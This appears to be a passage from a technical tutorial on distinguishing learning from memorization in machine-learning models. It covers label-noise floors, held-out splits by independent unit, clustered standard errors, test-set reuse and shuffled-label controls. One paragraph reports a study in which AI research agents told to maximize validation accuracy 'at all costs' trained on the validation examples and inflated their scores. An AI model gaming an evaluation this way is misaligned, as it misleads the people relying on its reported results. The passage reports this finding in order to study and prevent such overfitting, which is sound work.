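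Real annotation errors also tend to cluster on difficult inputs. Suppose the labels are coin flips on 40% of the inputs and always right on the rest. Overall, 20% of them are still wrong, and the best accuracy is still 80%. But a model can learn which inputs are hard and be confident only on the others, which lowers the loss floor to $0.4 \times 0.693 = 0.277$. A training loss of 0.35 would then not be evidence of memorization. Training accuracy above 80% is a safer sign here, although it also fails if annotators make the same mistake so consistently that a model can learn to predict it.

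### Shared patterns first, noise later

Networks trained on partly wrong labels usually learn the patterns that many examples share before they memorize the exceptions. Arpit and colleagues gave this account in 2017. When they replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones, validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fitted the noise. Dropout slowed the memorization of random labels with little harm to learning from real ones.

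Liu and colleagues saw the same order with 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong. Their network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled photographs, then later switched to the wrong labels. They also proved the same thing happens in a simple linear model, so it isn't unique to deep networks.

The gradient formula from the first section explains why. For example, a training set might contain 100 photographs of frogs, 60 labelled "frog" and 40 labelled as something else. At the start, the model gives "frog" a probability of 0.1 for each photograph. Each correct label pushes the frog score up in proportion to 0.9, and each wrong label pushes it down in proportion to 0.1. The totals are 54 up and 4 down, so the model learns to recognize frogs. As it learns, the upward pushes shrink and the downward pushes grow, until both total 24 at a probability of 0.6.

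A model that used only features common to all frogs would stop improving at the noise floor. To reach a lower loss, it has to use details that distinguish one photograph from another, and a large network can find enough of them to fit every label. At the noise floor, each wrongly labelled photograph also produces a larger gradient at the model's output (0.6) than each correctly labelled one (0.4).

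This order gives practitioners a reason to stop training early. It also helps them find labelling errors, because wrongly labelled examples tend to have higher losses early in training, before the network memorizes them. After that, their losses look like those of correctly labelled examples. Rare but correct examples can also have high early losses, so a person needs to check the examples before deleting any.

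### Scoring against corrected labels

The experiment with incorrect sums in *Reason to Rote* directly shows the change from learning to memorization. Du and colleagues knew the correct answer to each sum they had mislabeled, so they could score the model on those training examples against both the wrong label and the correct one. For example, the training data included 3012 + 2473 = 7143, but training never paired that sum with its correct answer, 5485.

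By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly 100% of the wrongly labelled sums. After step 5,000, this accuracy began to fall, and accuracy measured against the wrong labels rose until it was nearly perfect. A second task, in which models had to combine two facts about people, showed a similar trend.

Anyone can use this diagnostic if they have some training examples with labels they know to be wrong and can correct. They can create them by corrupting a small share of the labels before training and keeping the originals, or by asking experts to recheck a sample. They then score each saved version of the model on those examples:

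| Match with corrected labels | Match with wrong labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | The model has learned little so far |
| High | Low | It has learned a rule from other examples |
| Low | High | It has memorized these labels |

A high score against the corrected labels is strong evidence of learning because the training labels on those examples push the model away from the right answer, so it must have got that answer from somewhere else. Du and colleagues found that this score closely matched accuracy on new sums before memorization began, so the training set can stand in for a validation set during that phase.

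A low score against the corrected labels is harder to interpret, because the addition model could still add after it had memorized the wrong answers. Finding out whether a rule has survived memorization requires testing the model on new examples. The diagnostic also can't distinguish the intended concept from a shortcut that gives the same correct labels. The evidence from Du and colleagues comes from small models on synthetic tasks with few wrong labels.

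### When memorization comes first

In *grokking*, a model memorizes the training data long before it generalizes, which reverses the usual order. Song and Ye measured this delay in their division models as the number of epochs between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 98% validation accuracy. Training accuracy is already nearly perfect during that time, so its curve can show almost no further improvement.

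Song and Ye tested their idea that grokking depends on whether memorizing or learning the rule is faster. They measured how long each model took to generalize on the division task, and how long a model of the same size took to memorize random labels carrying the same amount of information. Consistent grokking began at roughly the model size where memorizing became faster than generalizing. Memorization time rose steeply with the share of the model's estimated capacity that the labels would fill. According to their fitted curve, labels that fill a tenth of the capacity take about 37 epochs to memorize, and labels that fill half take about 3,100.

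Their fitted curves also predicted that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. The possibility of grokking is therefore a poor reason to excuse a model that has memorized its training data and fails on new examples. The model might generalize with more training, but the experiments cover small models on arithmetic, and nothing in the training curve shows that improvement is coming.

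Large language models can also memorize text very early. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and many versions saved during training. It counted a passage as memorized if the finished model, given 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 exactly. It then compared the loss on these passages over the course of training with the loss on passages that were about as common but not memorized.

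In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data had separated from the loss on the comparison group by step 256. For rarer memorized passages, this took until step 1,000, still less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, almost double the share in the comparison groups. Its score on a basic grammar test first plateaued at about the same time, so the model was memorizing text while it was still learning elementary English, or even before.

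This is consistent with the findings on wrong labels, because memorizing verbatim text is different from memorizing a wrong label. A wrong label contradicts a pattern that many other examples support, which may be why networks fit it late. Eichin and colleagues found that training on other data tended to undo the memorization of frequently repeated passages, which seem to need the repetition to stay memorized. It had little such effect on rarer passages. A language model may therefore already have memorized something at an early point on its training curve.

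### Validation curves that turn upward

The classic sign of memorization is a validation loss that falls and then rises while training loss keeps falling. For example, in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a language model trained for 100 epochs on a dataset about 40 times smaller than the recommended size. Its validation loss reached a low of 4.015 after 16 epochs and rose for the rest of training.

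*FictionalQA* (2025) tests the cause directly. Its training documents describe invented facts, so those facts can't have been in a model's earlier training data. Validation loss fell and then rose, and the model soon learned to reproduce the last 50 tokens of training documents word for word. It almost never did this for validation documents.

A rising validation loss doesn't always mean that a model is getting worse at its task. Suppose a two-class model is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.33. If its accuracy improves to 92% but its confidence rises to 0.999, the loss goes up to 0.55, because each remaining mistake adds much more to the loss. Howard and Whitaker saw this in one of their runs, where validation loss got worse in the last epoch while the model's ranking of the answers kept improving.

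Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned language models on long worked solutions, always for 51,200 updates. After one epoch on 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B averaged 17% accuracy on three sets of difficult mathematics and science questions. After 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, it averaged 39%, although the model had completely memorized the training solutions and its validation loss had risen substantially.

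Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers, which they did only 24% of the time after one epoch of training but 89% of the time after 32. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already had. The validation loss measured how well the model predicted the wording of someone else's solution, not whether it could solve the problem. More repetition did not always help. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% after eight epochs and had fallen to 12% by 128.

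### Smooth curves and sudden drops

A smooth loss curve is not a reliable sign of steady, healthy learning, because it can be the average of many sudden changes, whether the model is learning a rule or memorizing a passage. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in context during language-model training and found that each tended to fall in one fairly abrupt drop. The drops came at very different times, so the average over all tokens was smooth.

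For someone with only the curves to go on, the main features mean the following:

| Feature | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| First-pass loss, logged before each update, falls well below chance level | The model predicts new examples from the same source |
| Training loss drops suddenly at an epoch boundary | The model does better on examples it has seen |
| Training accuracy is clearly above the noise floor | The model is memorizing noise |
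| Validation loss rises while training loss falls | Memorization or overconfidence; accuracy on the real task helps to tell which |
| Training loss reaches zero after several epochs | Nothing about new examples |
| The curve is smooth, or falls quickly | Nothing about whether the model is learning or memorizing |

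## Choosing held-out data that tests the intended concept

A test score describes how a model performs on examples like those in the test set, so the choice of held-out data determines what a good score can support. People running a check should therefore start by stating their claim. Suppose a model detects skin cancer in photographs, and the data contain about ten photographs of each patient, taken at several clinics. At least three claims are possible:

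| Claim: the model works on | Hold out | What could still produce a good score without the intended concept |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same patients | Random photographs | Recognizing the patients |
| New patients at the same clinics | All the photographs of some patients | Recognizing a clinic's camera |
| New clinics | All the photographs from some clinics | A shortcut that works at every clinic tried |

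The weakest claim is sometimes enough. For example, a model that only monitors moles on patients in its training data only needs to work on new photographs of those patients' moles. But most people who report a test score want to make a stronger claim, which a random split of the photographs can't support.

### Splitting by independent unit

The *independent unit* is the smallest group of examples that we can treat as separate from the others. In the skin cancer data, this is the patient. Splitting by patient means putting all of a patient's photographs in the same set, whether training, validation or test.

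Splitting the photographs at random usually puts photographs of the same patient in both the training and test data. If 80% go into training, the chance that none of a test patient's other nine photographs is in the training data is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. Even with two photographs per patient, 80% of the test photographs have the same patient's other photograph in the training data. In *bioLeak*, a software package for biomedical data, Korkmaz (2026) warns that a model can then partly recognize the subject instead of the biological signal. The risk is highest when the outcome stays the same for each person, as a diagnosis usually does.

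A random split can reward memorized noise. If a doctor misdiagnosed a patient, all ten of that patient's photographs carry the wrong label. A model that has memorized the error from eight photographs in the training set will probably repeat it on the two in the test set, and those answers will be scored as correct. Suppose 10% of patients, at random, have a wrong diagnosis. Measured against the recorded labels, a model's expected accuracy on new patients can't exceed 90%, but a model that recognizes patients could score close to 100% on a random split.

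The unit to hold out depends on the kind of data. For questions about a text, it is usually the text. For laboratory measurements, it may be the batch that a machine processed together, and for data pooled from several studies, it may be the study. Developers of a spam filter that will work on next month's mail should split by time, training it on earlier messages and testing it on later ones. Korkmaz's package supports splits by subject, batch, study and time, and can combine them.

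The validation set should be split the same way as the test set. Otherwise developers will tend to pick the model that is best at recognizing patients, and discover the mistake only at the final test.

### Shortcuts present in both halves

A random split puts every common pattern in the data into both the training and test sets, so an ordinary test can't expose the spam filter's mail-server shortcut from the first section. In *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Chaibub Neto (2018) separates the structure that inputs share because they have the same label from their background structure. He expects a test set to share the label-related structure with the training set, but little of the background. That is reasonable for the incidental details of single photographs, but not for background as common as the server's name.

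More test data of the same kind wouldn't help much. Let $c$ be the intended rule and $s$ the shortcut. Their accuracies can differ only because of inputs on which they give different answers, so

$$|\text{accuracy}(c) - \text{accuracy}(s)| \le P\bigl(c(x) \ne s(x)\bigr).$$

If classifying messages by server name gives the same answer as the intended rule on 98% of messages, the two rules' accuracies differ by at most 2 points, and only about 20 messages in a test set of 1,000 can distinguish them. If the rules always agree, no test set from that source can distinguish them, however large.

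The direct solution is to collect the disagreements. A test set could consist of 200 messages, half of them spam sent through other servers and half of them legitimate mail sent through the spammers' server. A filter that applies the intended rule would get nearly all of these right, and one that relies on the server's name would get nearly all of them wrong. This works only if somebody has thought of the shortcut. Holding out whole servers, or whole clinics, can also expose shortcuts that nobody suspected, provided they differ from one server or clinic to the next. (Tests of whether a language model has learned a value need new kinds of situation for the same reason.)

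A poor score on a new source is harder to interpret than a good one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how researchers closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every model they tried did substantially worse on the new images. So if a model scores ten points lower at a new clinic, it may have relied on a shortcut, or the new photographs may be harder or differ in some other way. One way to check is to train a second model on photographs from the new clinic and test it on other patients there. If it also scores ten points below the first model's score at the original clinic, the new photographs are probably harder.

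### The precision of a score

Even with the right split, a test score is an estimate from a limited sample. If a model gets a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent test examples right, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. A score of 90% on 1,000 examples has a standard error of 0.95 points, for an interval of 88.1% to 91.9%. Halving the interval takes four times as many examples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every language-model score.

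The formula is too optimistic when examples come in groups. If the skin cancer model gets one photograph of a patient right, it will probably get the patient's other photographs right too. Suppose the groups all have $m$ examples, and let $r$ be the correlation between the model's results (right or wrong) on two examples from the same group. Write $v = p(1-p)$ for the variance of a single result. The total for one group then has variance $mv + m(m-1)rv$, because it contains $m$ results and $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different results. There are $n/m$ independent groups, so the variance of the overall score is

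$$\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{n}{m}\bigl(mv + m(m-1)rv\bigr) = \frac{v}{n}\bigl(1+(m-1)r\bigr).$$

The factor $1+(m-1)r$ is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, takes from survey research. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With 1,000 photographs of 100 patients and $r = 0.9$, the effective size is $1{,}000/9.1$, or about 110. The standard error of a 90% score rises from 0.95 points to 2.9, and the interval becomes 84.4% to 95.6%. Taking 100 photographs of each patient, 10,000 in all, would raise the effective size only to about 111, while taking ten photographs of each of 200 patients would raise it to about 220.

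The correlation depends on the model and the task, so it is better to measure it than to guess. At $r = 0.1$, the same 1,000 photographs would count as 526. Miller gives a formula that doesn't require equal groups or a separate estimate of $r$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \ne j}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}.$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on example $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. The sum is large if the model tends to do well on everything in some groups and badly on everything in others.

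Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

Both formulas are unreliable on small samples. According to GYROval, the clustered formula tends to underestimate the standard error when there are few groups, and the usual minimum is about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, significance tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the simple formula with fewer than a few hundred examples. For a perfect score, that formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true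 accuracy of 86% would get 20 out of 20 right about 5% of the time.

Comparing two models on the same examples gives a more precise answer than comparing their separate intervals, because both tend to find the same examples hard. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' scores on individual examples. If both models have a standard error of 0.95 points and $\rho = 0.5$, the error of the difference is also 0.95 points. Ignoring the correlation would give 1.34.

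### How repeated use wears out a test set

These formulas assume that nobody used the test set to build or choose the model. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on competition leaderboards, showed how badly a score can mislead when this assumption fails. With a slight change to their method, someone who knows nothing at all about a task can score 71% on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items:

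1. Fill in 500 answer sheets by flipping a coin for every answer. Include answers to some new items that don't count toward the score.
2. Submit every sheet and note its score on the 1,000 test items.
3. Invert each sheet that scored below 50%, turning every yes into a no and every no into a yes. A sheet that scored 49% now scores 51%.
4. Combine the sheets by majority vote on each item.

Let $k$ be the number of sheets and $n$ the number of test items. The score of a random sheet has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 1.58 points here. After the inversions no sheet is below 50%, and the average sheet is above it by the mean absolute deviation of a normal distribution:

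$$a = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}} \approx 0.0126.$$

So on any test item, each sheet is right with probability of about 0.5126. That is a tiny advantage, but the vote adds up 500 of them. The expected number of correct votes is $k/2 + ka$, or about 256.3, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}/2$, or 11.2. The majority is right if there are more than 250 correct votes, and the probability of this is

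$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{ka}{\sqrt{k}/2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) = \Phi(0.564) \approx 0.71,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the new items the inversions carry no information, so the majority vote is right 50% of the time. Yet by the standard-error formula, the score of 71% is more than 13 standard errors above chance.

Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring sheets instead of inverting them. That leaves about 250 sheets, which by the same calculation would score about 65%. In their simulation, they used 4,000 scored items and 8,000 unscored ones. As they submitted more sheets, the score on the scored items climbed, but accuracy on the unscored items stayed close to 50%.

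Most of the inflation comes from using the scores to construct a new answer. Someone who just reported the best of the 500 random sheets would get about 55%. For $k$ models fixed in advance and tested on $n$ examples, the largest error grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$, so it stays limited even with hundreds of models. When each model can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. A developer can do much the same thing without cheating, by training many models, keeping the ones that do well on the test set and averaging their predictions.

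### How much reuse has distorted real benchmarks

In practice, reuse has done much less harm than this example suggests. The best-known evidence comes from new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026). If researchers had overfitted the old test sets, newer models should have lost more accuracy, since their developers had seen more scores. But *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reports that models with higher scores on the old sets also had higher scores on the new ones, and that on CIFAR-10 the better models lost less. The drops therefore seem to come mostly from differences between the old and new images.

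*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) examined more than 100 contests on the platform Kaggle, where entrants can repeatedly check their scores on one set of data but are ranked at the end on a separate set. It also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five image and language datasets to measure the effect of tuning on the test set. For each type of model, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best using either a validation set or the test set itself. Using the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by as much as 2.8 points on RTE, a small language dataset. In 35 of 40 cases, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. It still made comparisons unfair, since 18 of the 40 overtook a competitor when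 only one model was tuned on the test set, compared with two when all of them were.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives one likely reason the damage is modest. Real models make similar predictions, so trying many of them reveals less about the test labels than trying many random sheets. Having more classes likely helps too. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) deliberately attacked ImageNet's 1,000-class test set of 50,000 images. Their best attack started from a good model and gained only about 3% with 5,000 queries. On a two-class test of the same size, the random-sheet method would gain about 10 points with as many queries.

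This evidence is reassuring about honest tuning on large test sets, but less so for small ones, as the simulation with six test points in the first section showed. Fregonara and colleagues also point out that they used random search, and that methods that learn from earlier results could inflate scores more. An inflation of a few percentage points hardly affects the conclusion that a model with 86% accuracy on a balanced two-class task has learned something, but it could account for all of the margin above chance in a 54% score.

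AI agents that do machine-learning research can query a test set far more often than people do, and how much they overfit depends heavily on what they can see. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, for up to several hundred rounds each. Agents that saw only validation scores showed no overfitting. When the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs", the agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen.

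### Keeping a final test valid

The simplest remedy for reuse of held-out data is a final test set that someone other than the developers keeps until all choices are final, including the choice of measure. The standard-error formulas then apply without any allowance for reuse. This works only once, because if the developers see the score, change the model and test again, the set has become a validation set. For most projects this is the best option, since it requires only setting aside some examples and a little discipline.

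Organizers of a shared benchmark have to score many submissions, so they need to limit what each score reveals. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Even without a margin, only about seven of 500 random submissions would be expected to beat all the earlier ones, so the method hides most of the information the majority vote needs. The worst-case error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

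However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take about a million examples, and notes that entrants could defeat the method by opening a new account for each submission. Blum and Hardt found that the Ladder barely changed the ranking of real entries to a Kaggle contest, because there had been little overfitting to prevent.

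Bertran and colleagues used a stricter version that tells an agent only whether its latest model beat the previous best. With 5,000 validation examples, a limit of 50 queries and at most seven improvements, they could guarantee with 95% confidence that the first model's score was within 2.4 points of its true accuracy, and the seventh's within 4.7. The agents did at least as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores, so limiting feedback seems to do little harm in automated research.

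Another approach is to add noise. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes letting analysts access the held-out data only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers barely depend on any single example. According to Feldman and colleagues, this reduces the worst-case error from roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$ to $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$.

If a test set has already been used heavily, the best check is fresh data from the same source. Fregonara and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 with 2,000 newly collected images. On these images, the settings chosen on the old test set did no better than those chosen on validation data, so their small advantage on the old test set had been an artifact. Because new data can be harder than old data, a few older models should also be scored on both sets. If a new model loses much more accuracy than the older models do, its developers have probably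 fitted it to the old test set.

Bertran and colleagues also found a check that needs no new data. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning method in at most 128 tokens, and asked it to rebuild the model without access to the validation set. An advantage that came from the validation examples should disappear in the rebuilt model. The rebuilt models fell short of the originals at all 38 of the overfitted checkpoints, and at only six of the other 64.

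## Running a shuffled-label control

A held-out score of 55% on a balanced two-class test could reflect real learning, luck, or a bug that leaks test answers into training. The standard-error formulas account only for luck and assume everything else was done correctly. A *shuffled-label control* tests the whole procedure. The developer randomly reassigns the real labels among the examples, then trains and evaluates again. The labels now have nothing to do with the inputs, so the results show what the procedure produces when there is no rule to learn, and the original score can be compared with them.

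A shuffled-label control checks one particular result, so it has to use the same model, data and settings as that result. Zhang and colleagues used random labels for a broader purpose, to find out what networks can fit in general.

### The procedure

1. Run the complete procedure on the real labels and record the held-out score.
2. Shuffle the labels. Unlike drawing new ones, this keeps the number of examples in each class, so the chance level stays the same.
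3. Rerun every step that uses the labels, such as choosing input features, tuning the learning rate and deciding when to stop training.
4. Train a new model from fresh initial weights on the shuffled training labels.
5. Score it on the test inputs against the shuffled test labels.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with a new shuffle each time, $B$ times in all.
7. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as good as the real one. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is

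$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

The formula follows from the hypothesis under test, which *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) states as independence between the data and the labels. If they are independent, the real labels are one more random arrangement, and the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the $1+B$ scores. It ranks first with probability $1/(1+B)$, first or second with probability $2/(1+B)$, and so on. If none of 100 shuffles scores as well as the real labels, $p = 1/101$, or 0.0099.

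Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a developer trains 500 models, scores them all on 1,000 yes-or-no test items and reports the best score. Even if none of the models has learned anything, the best will score about 55% by chance. A control that repeats the whole search on each set of shuffled labels will also give scores of about 55%, so the reported score will correctly look ordinary. A control that retrains only the winning model will give scores around 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the reported score will wrongly look like evidence of learning.

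In an example from Korkmaz, a model predicted three-year survival from gene-expression data. Its performance was measured by *AUC*, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Korkmaz deliberately added three leaky input columns, one of them a noisy copy of the outcome, and the AUC rose from 0.717 to 0.810. But the p-value was 0.002 with or without these columns, the lowest value that 500 shuffles can give. The shuffles did not change the leaky columns, so the shuffled scores stayed near 0.5. If Korkmaz had shuffled the outcomes each time before building the leaky columns, the noisy copy would have matched the shuffled outcome, and the shuffled scores would have risen too.

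### Reading the p-value

A p-value from shuffling depends on the number of shuffles as well as on the strength of the evidence, so it's worth reporting the average and spread of the shuffled scores next to it. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, does this for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Zare passed the recordings through pretrained networks, including two called REVE and BIOT, and trained a *probe* (a small classifier) on their output. Each of these results used 100 shuffles:

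| Task | Network | Real AUC | Shuffled AUC (mean ± standard deviation) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.0990 |

No run with shuffled labels matched the real score on the first two tasks. On the task of telling the two dementias apart, one shuffled run matched BIOT's score and nine matched REVE's.

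The seizure and Alzheimer's results have the same p-value, but the real score is 29 standard deviations above the shuffled mean for seizures and fewer than five for Alzheimer's. This is mostly because the Alzheimer's task has far fewer labels to shuffle. It has 13,170 four-second clips, but they come from 65 people with one diagnosis each, and Zare shuffled the 65 diagnoses. If $n_1$ independent cases and $n_0$ independent controls have meaningless labels, the standard deviation of the AUC is

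$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}},$$

which is 0.073 for the 36 patients and 29 healthy people in this task. Treating the clips as independent would have given about 0.005. Shuffling by person therefore accounts for the grouping of the data without a separate estimate of the design effect.

In the seizure task, each of the 23 children contributed both kinds of clip, so Zare shuffled the clip labels within each child. Neighbouring clips from one seizure probably resemble each other, but shuffling them separately treats them as independent, so the true spread may be wider than 0.010. It would have to be far wider to explain a score of 0.793.

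With few independent units, the p-value also has a minimum that more shuffles can't lower. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) describes retraining on every possible arrangement of the labels. With $M$ arrangements, the p-value can't be lower than $1/M$. Six patients, three of them with the disease, allow only 20 arrangements, so the minimum is 0.05. The practical minimum is usually 0.10, because a model retrained with all the positive and negative labels swapped gets the same score.

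Results near a threshold need more shuffles. If the true p-value is 0.05, an estimate from 100 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.022, so it could easily come out at 0.03 or 0.08. With 1,000 shuffles, the standard error is 0.007.

### Training loss with nothing to learn

Shuffled runs have two uses. They show what held-out scores chance would produce, which is the basis for the p-value. They also show how far the *training* loss falls when there is nothing to learn. One or two runs are enough for the second use, because different shuffles of the same labels are about equally hard to fit.

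If the training loss also reaches zero on shuffled labels, reaching zero on the real labels is not evidence of learning. If the shuffled-label loss stays near chance level for the same number of epochs, the procedure can't memorize that many labels in that time, so a low loss on the real labels must come mainly from patterns that many examples share. The small classifier of clothing pictures should stay near chance on shuffled labels, because it has the capacity to memorize only about 14% of its labels.

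The comparison is harder to interpret when the loss falls on shuffled labels but falls further on real ones. Suppose it starts at 2.30 and falls to 1.50 on shuffled labels and 0.20 on real ones. The difference between the two drops doesn't measure how much the model learned, because a model that has learned a rule from the real labels only needs to memorize the exceptions and may have plenty of capacity for them.

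A brain-imaging study shows why a shuffled-label control needs separate curves for training and test loss. In *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (October 2026), Rashidi, Bain and colleagues trained a network to compare MRI scans of two people and predict which was better at mentally rotating objects. They had scans of only 108 people, but pairing them gave thousands of comparisons. With the real scores, the loss fell on both the training data and the held-out people. With shuffled scores, the training loss kept falling, but the test loss diverged from it and performance dropped toward chance.

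So the falling test loss, unlike the falling training loss, was evidence that the network had learned something about spatial ability. The test loss was slightly biased, though, because Rashidi and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the held-out people stopped improving, which makes those people validation data. A run on shuffled labels with the same stopping rule gets the same small advantage, so comparing the two runs is fairer than using the score on the real labels alone.

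Rashidi and colleagues conclude that the network found a real anatomical signal and that artifacts, memorization and spurious correlations can't explain its performance. The control is good evidence against memorization, but not against spurious correlations. If people with larger heads happened to do better on the test for some unrelated reason, the network could have used head size. Shuffling the scores would have broken that link too, and the curves would have looked the same.

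### Which labels to shuffle

The flaws a control can reveal depend on which labels are shuffled. Take the skin cancer data again, with ten photographs per patient, and suppose half the patients have cancer. A developer splits the photographs at random, so a model that recognizes patients scores close to 100% even if it has learned nothing about cancer.

In one version of the control, the developer shuffles only the training labels and scores the model against the real test labels. Each patient's training photographs now carry a mixture of diagnoses, so recognizing the patient doesn't help. The model scores about 50%, and the control fails to detect the flaw. It can detect information about the test labels that reaches the model other than through the training labels. For example, if the developer used the test labels to choose the input features, the score will tend to be above 50%. A pretrained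 model may also score above 50%, because it may already be able to do part of the task. Shuffling only the training labels is also enough for studying training loss.

In this version, the developer shuffles the labels of all the photographs individually before the split, then scores the model against the shuffled test labels. A patient's training photographs don't help the model predict the labels of the same patient's test photographs, so it again scores about 50%. The real score of nearly 100% therefore looks highly significant, and the control doesn't reveal that repeated patients produced it.

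The control shuffles all the labels before the data is split, and it shuffles them by independent unit. If the unit is a patient with ten photographs, all ten get the same shuffled diagnosis. If the split then puts some of those photographs in the training set and others in the test set, a model that recognizes the patient can carry the diagnosis from one to the other. A test score close to 100% on these meaningless diagnoses exposes the flaw in the split.

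The table gives the shuffled scores to expect for three kinds of problem, provided the control reruns every label-dependent step:

| Problem | Training labels only | Row by row | By patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer used test labels to choose features or settings | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance |
| The same patients are in the training and test data | Chance | Chance | Above chance |
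| Most of the cancer patients came from a clinic with a different camera | Chance | Chance | Chance |

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, shuffled labels by person to test classifiers for Parkinson's disease. In one dataset, 22 people, half of them with the disease, had each made at least 100 voice recordings on their phones. The researchers split the recordings about evenly between the training and test sets. Over 1,000 shuffles, the AUC was centred on 0.95. The AUC with the real labels fell in the middle of the shuffled ones, so the classifier was mostly recognizing voices and had learned little or nothing about the disease.

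For a finger-tapping test with the same number of people, the shuffled scores were also well above 0.5, but the real score was in their upper tail. That classifier had learned something about Parkinson's as well as about the individuals. With more people in the data, the shuffled scores fell, presumably because it is harder to tell 240 voices apart than 22. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), an earlier account of the method, notes that the shuffled scores always centre on chance when the split keeps all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set.

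Shuffling by person shows that a score is inflated, but finding the correct score takes a test on new people. Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) did both in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*. They recorded 1,600 hand movements by 40 children, half of them autistic, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. With a random split of the movements, accuracy was 100%, even with only four children in the training data. A classifier trained to name the child who made each movement was also perfect. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses by child, every shuffled score was above 50%, and about one in six was perfect (p = 0.170).

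When the data was split by child, accuracy fell to 75% and the shuffled-label scores centred on 50%, for a p-value of 0.01. The groups did differ, but the perfect score from the random split had obscured this. Accuracy on new children was at chance with four or ten children in the training data, and rose to 61% with 20 and 75% with 39. A model can therefore fail a shuffled-label control because the dataset is too small, even when the inputs contain signal.

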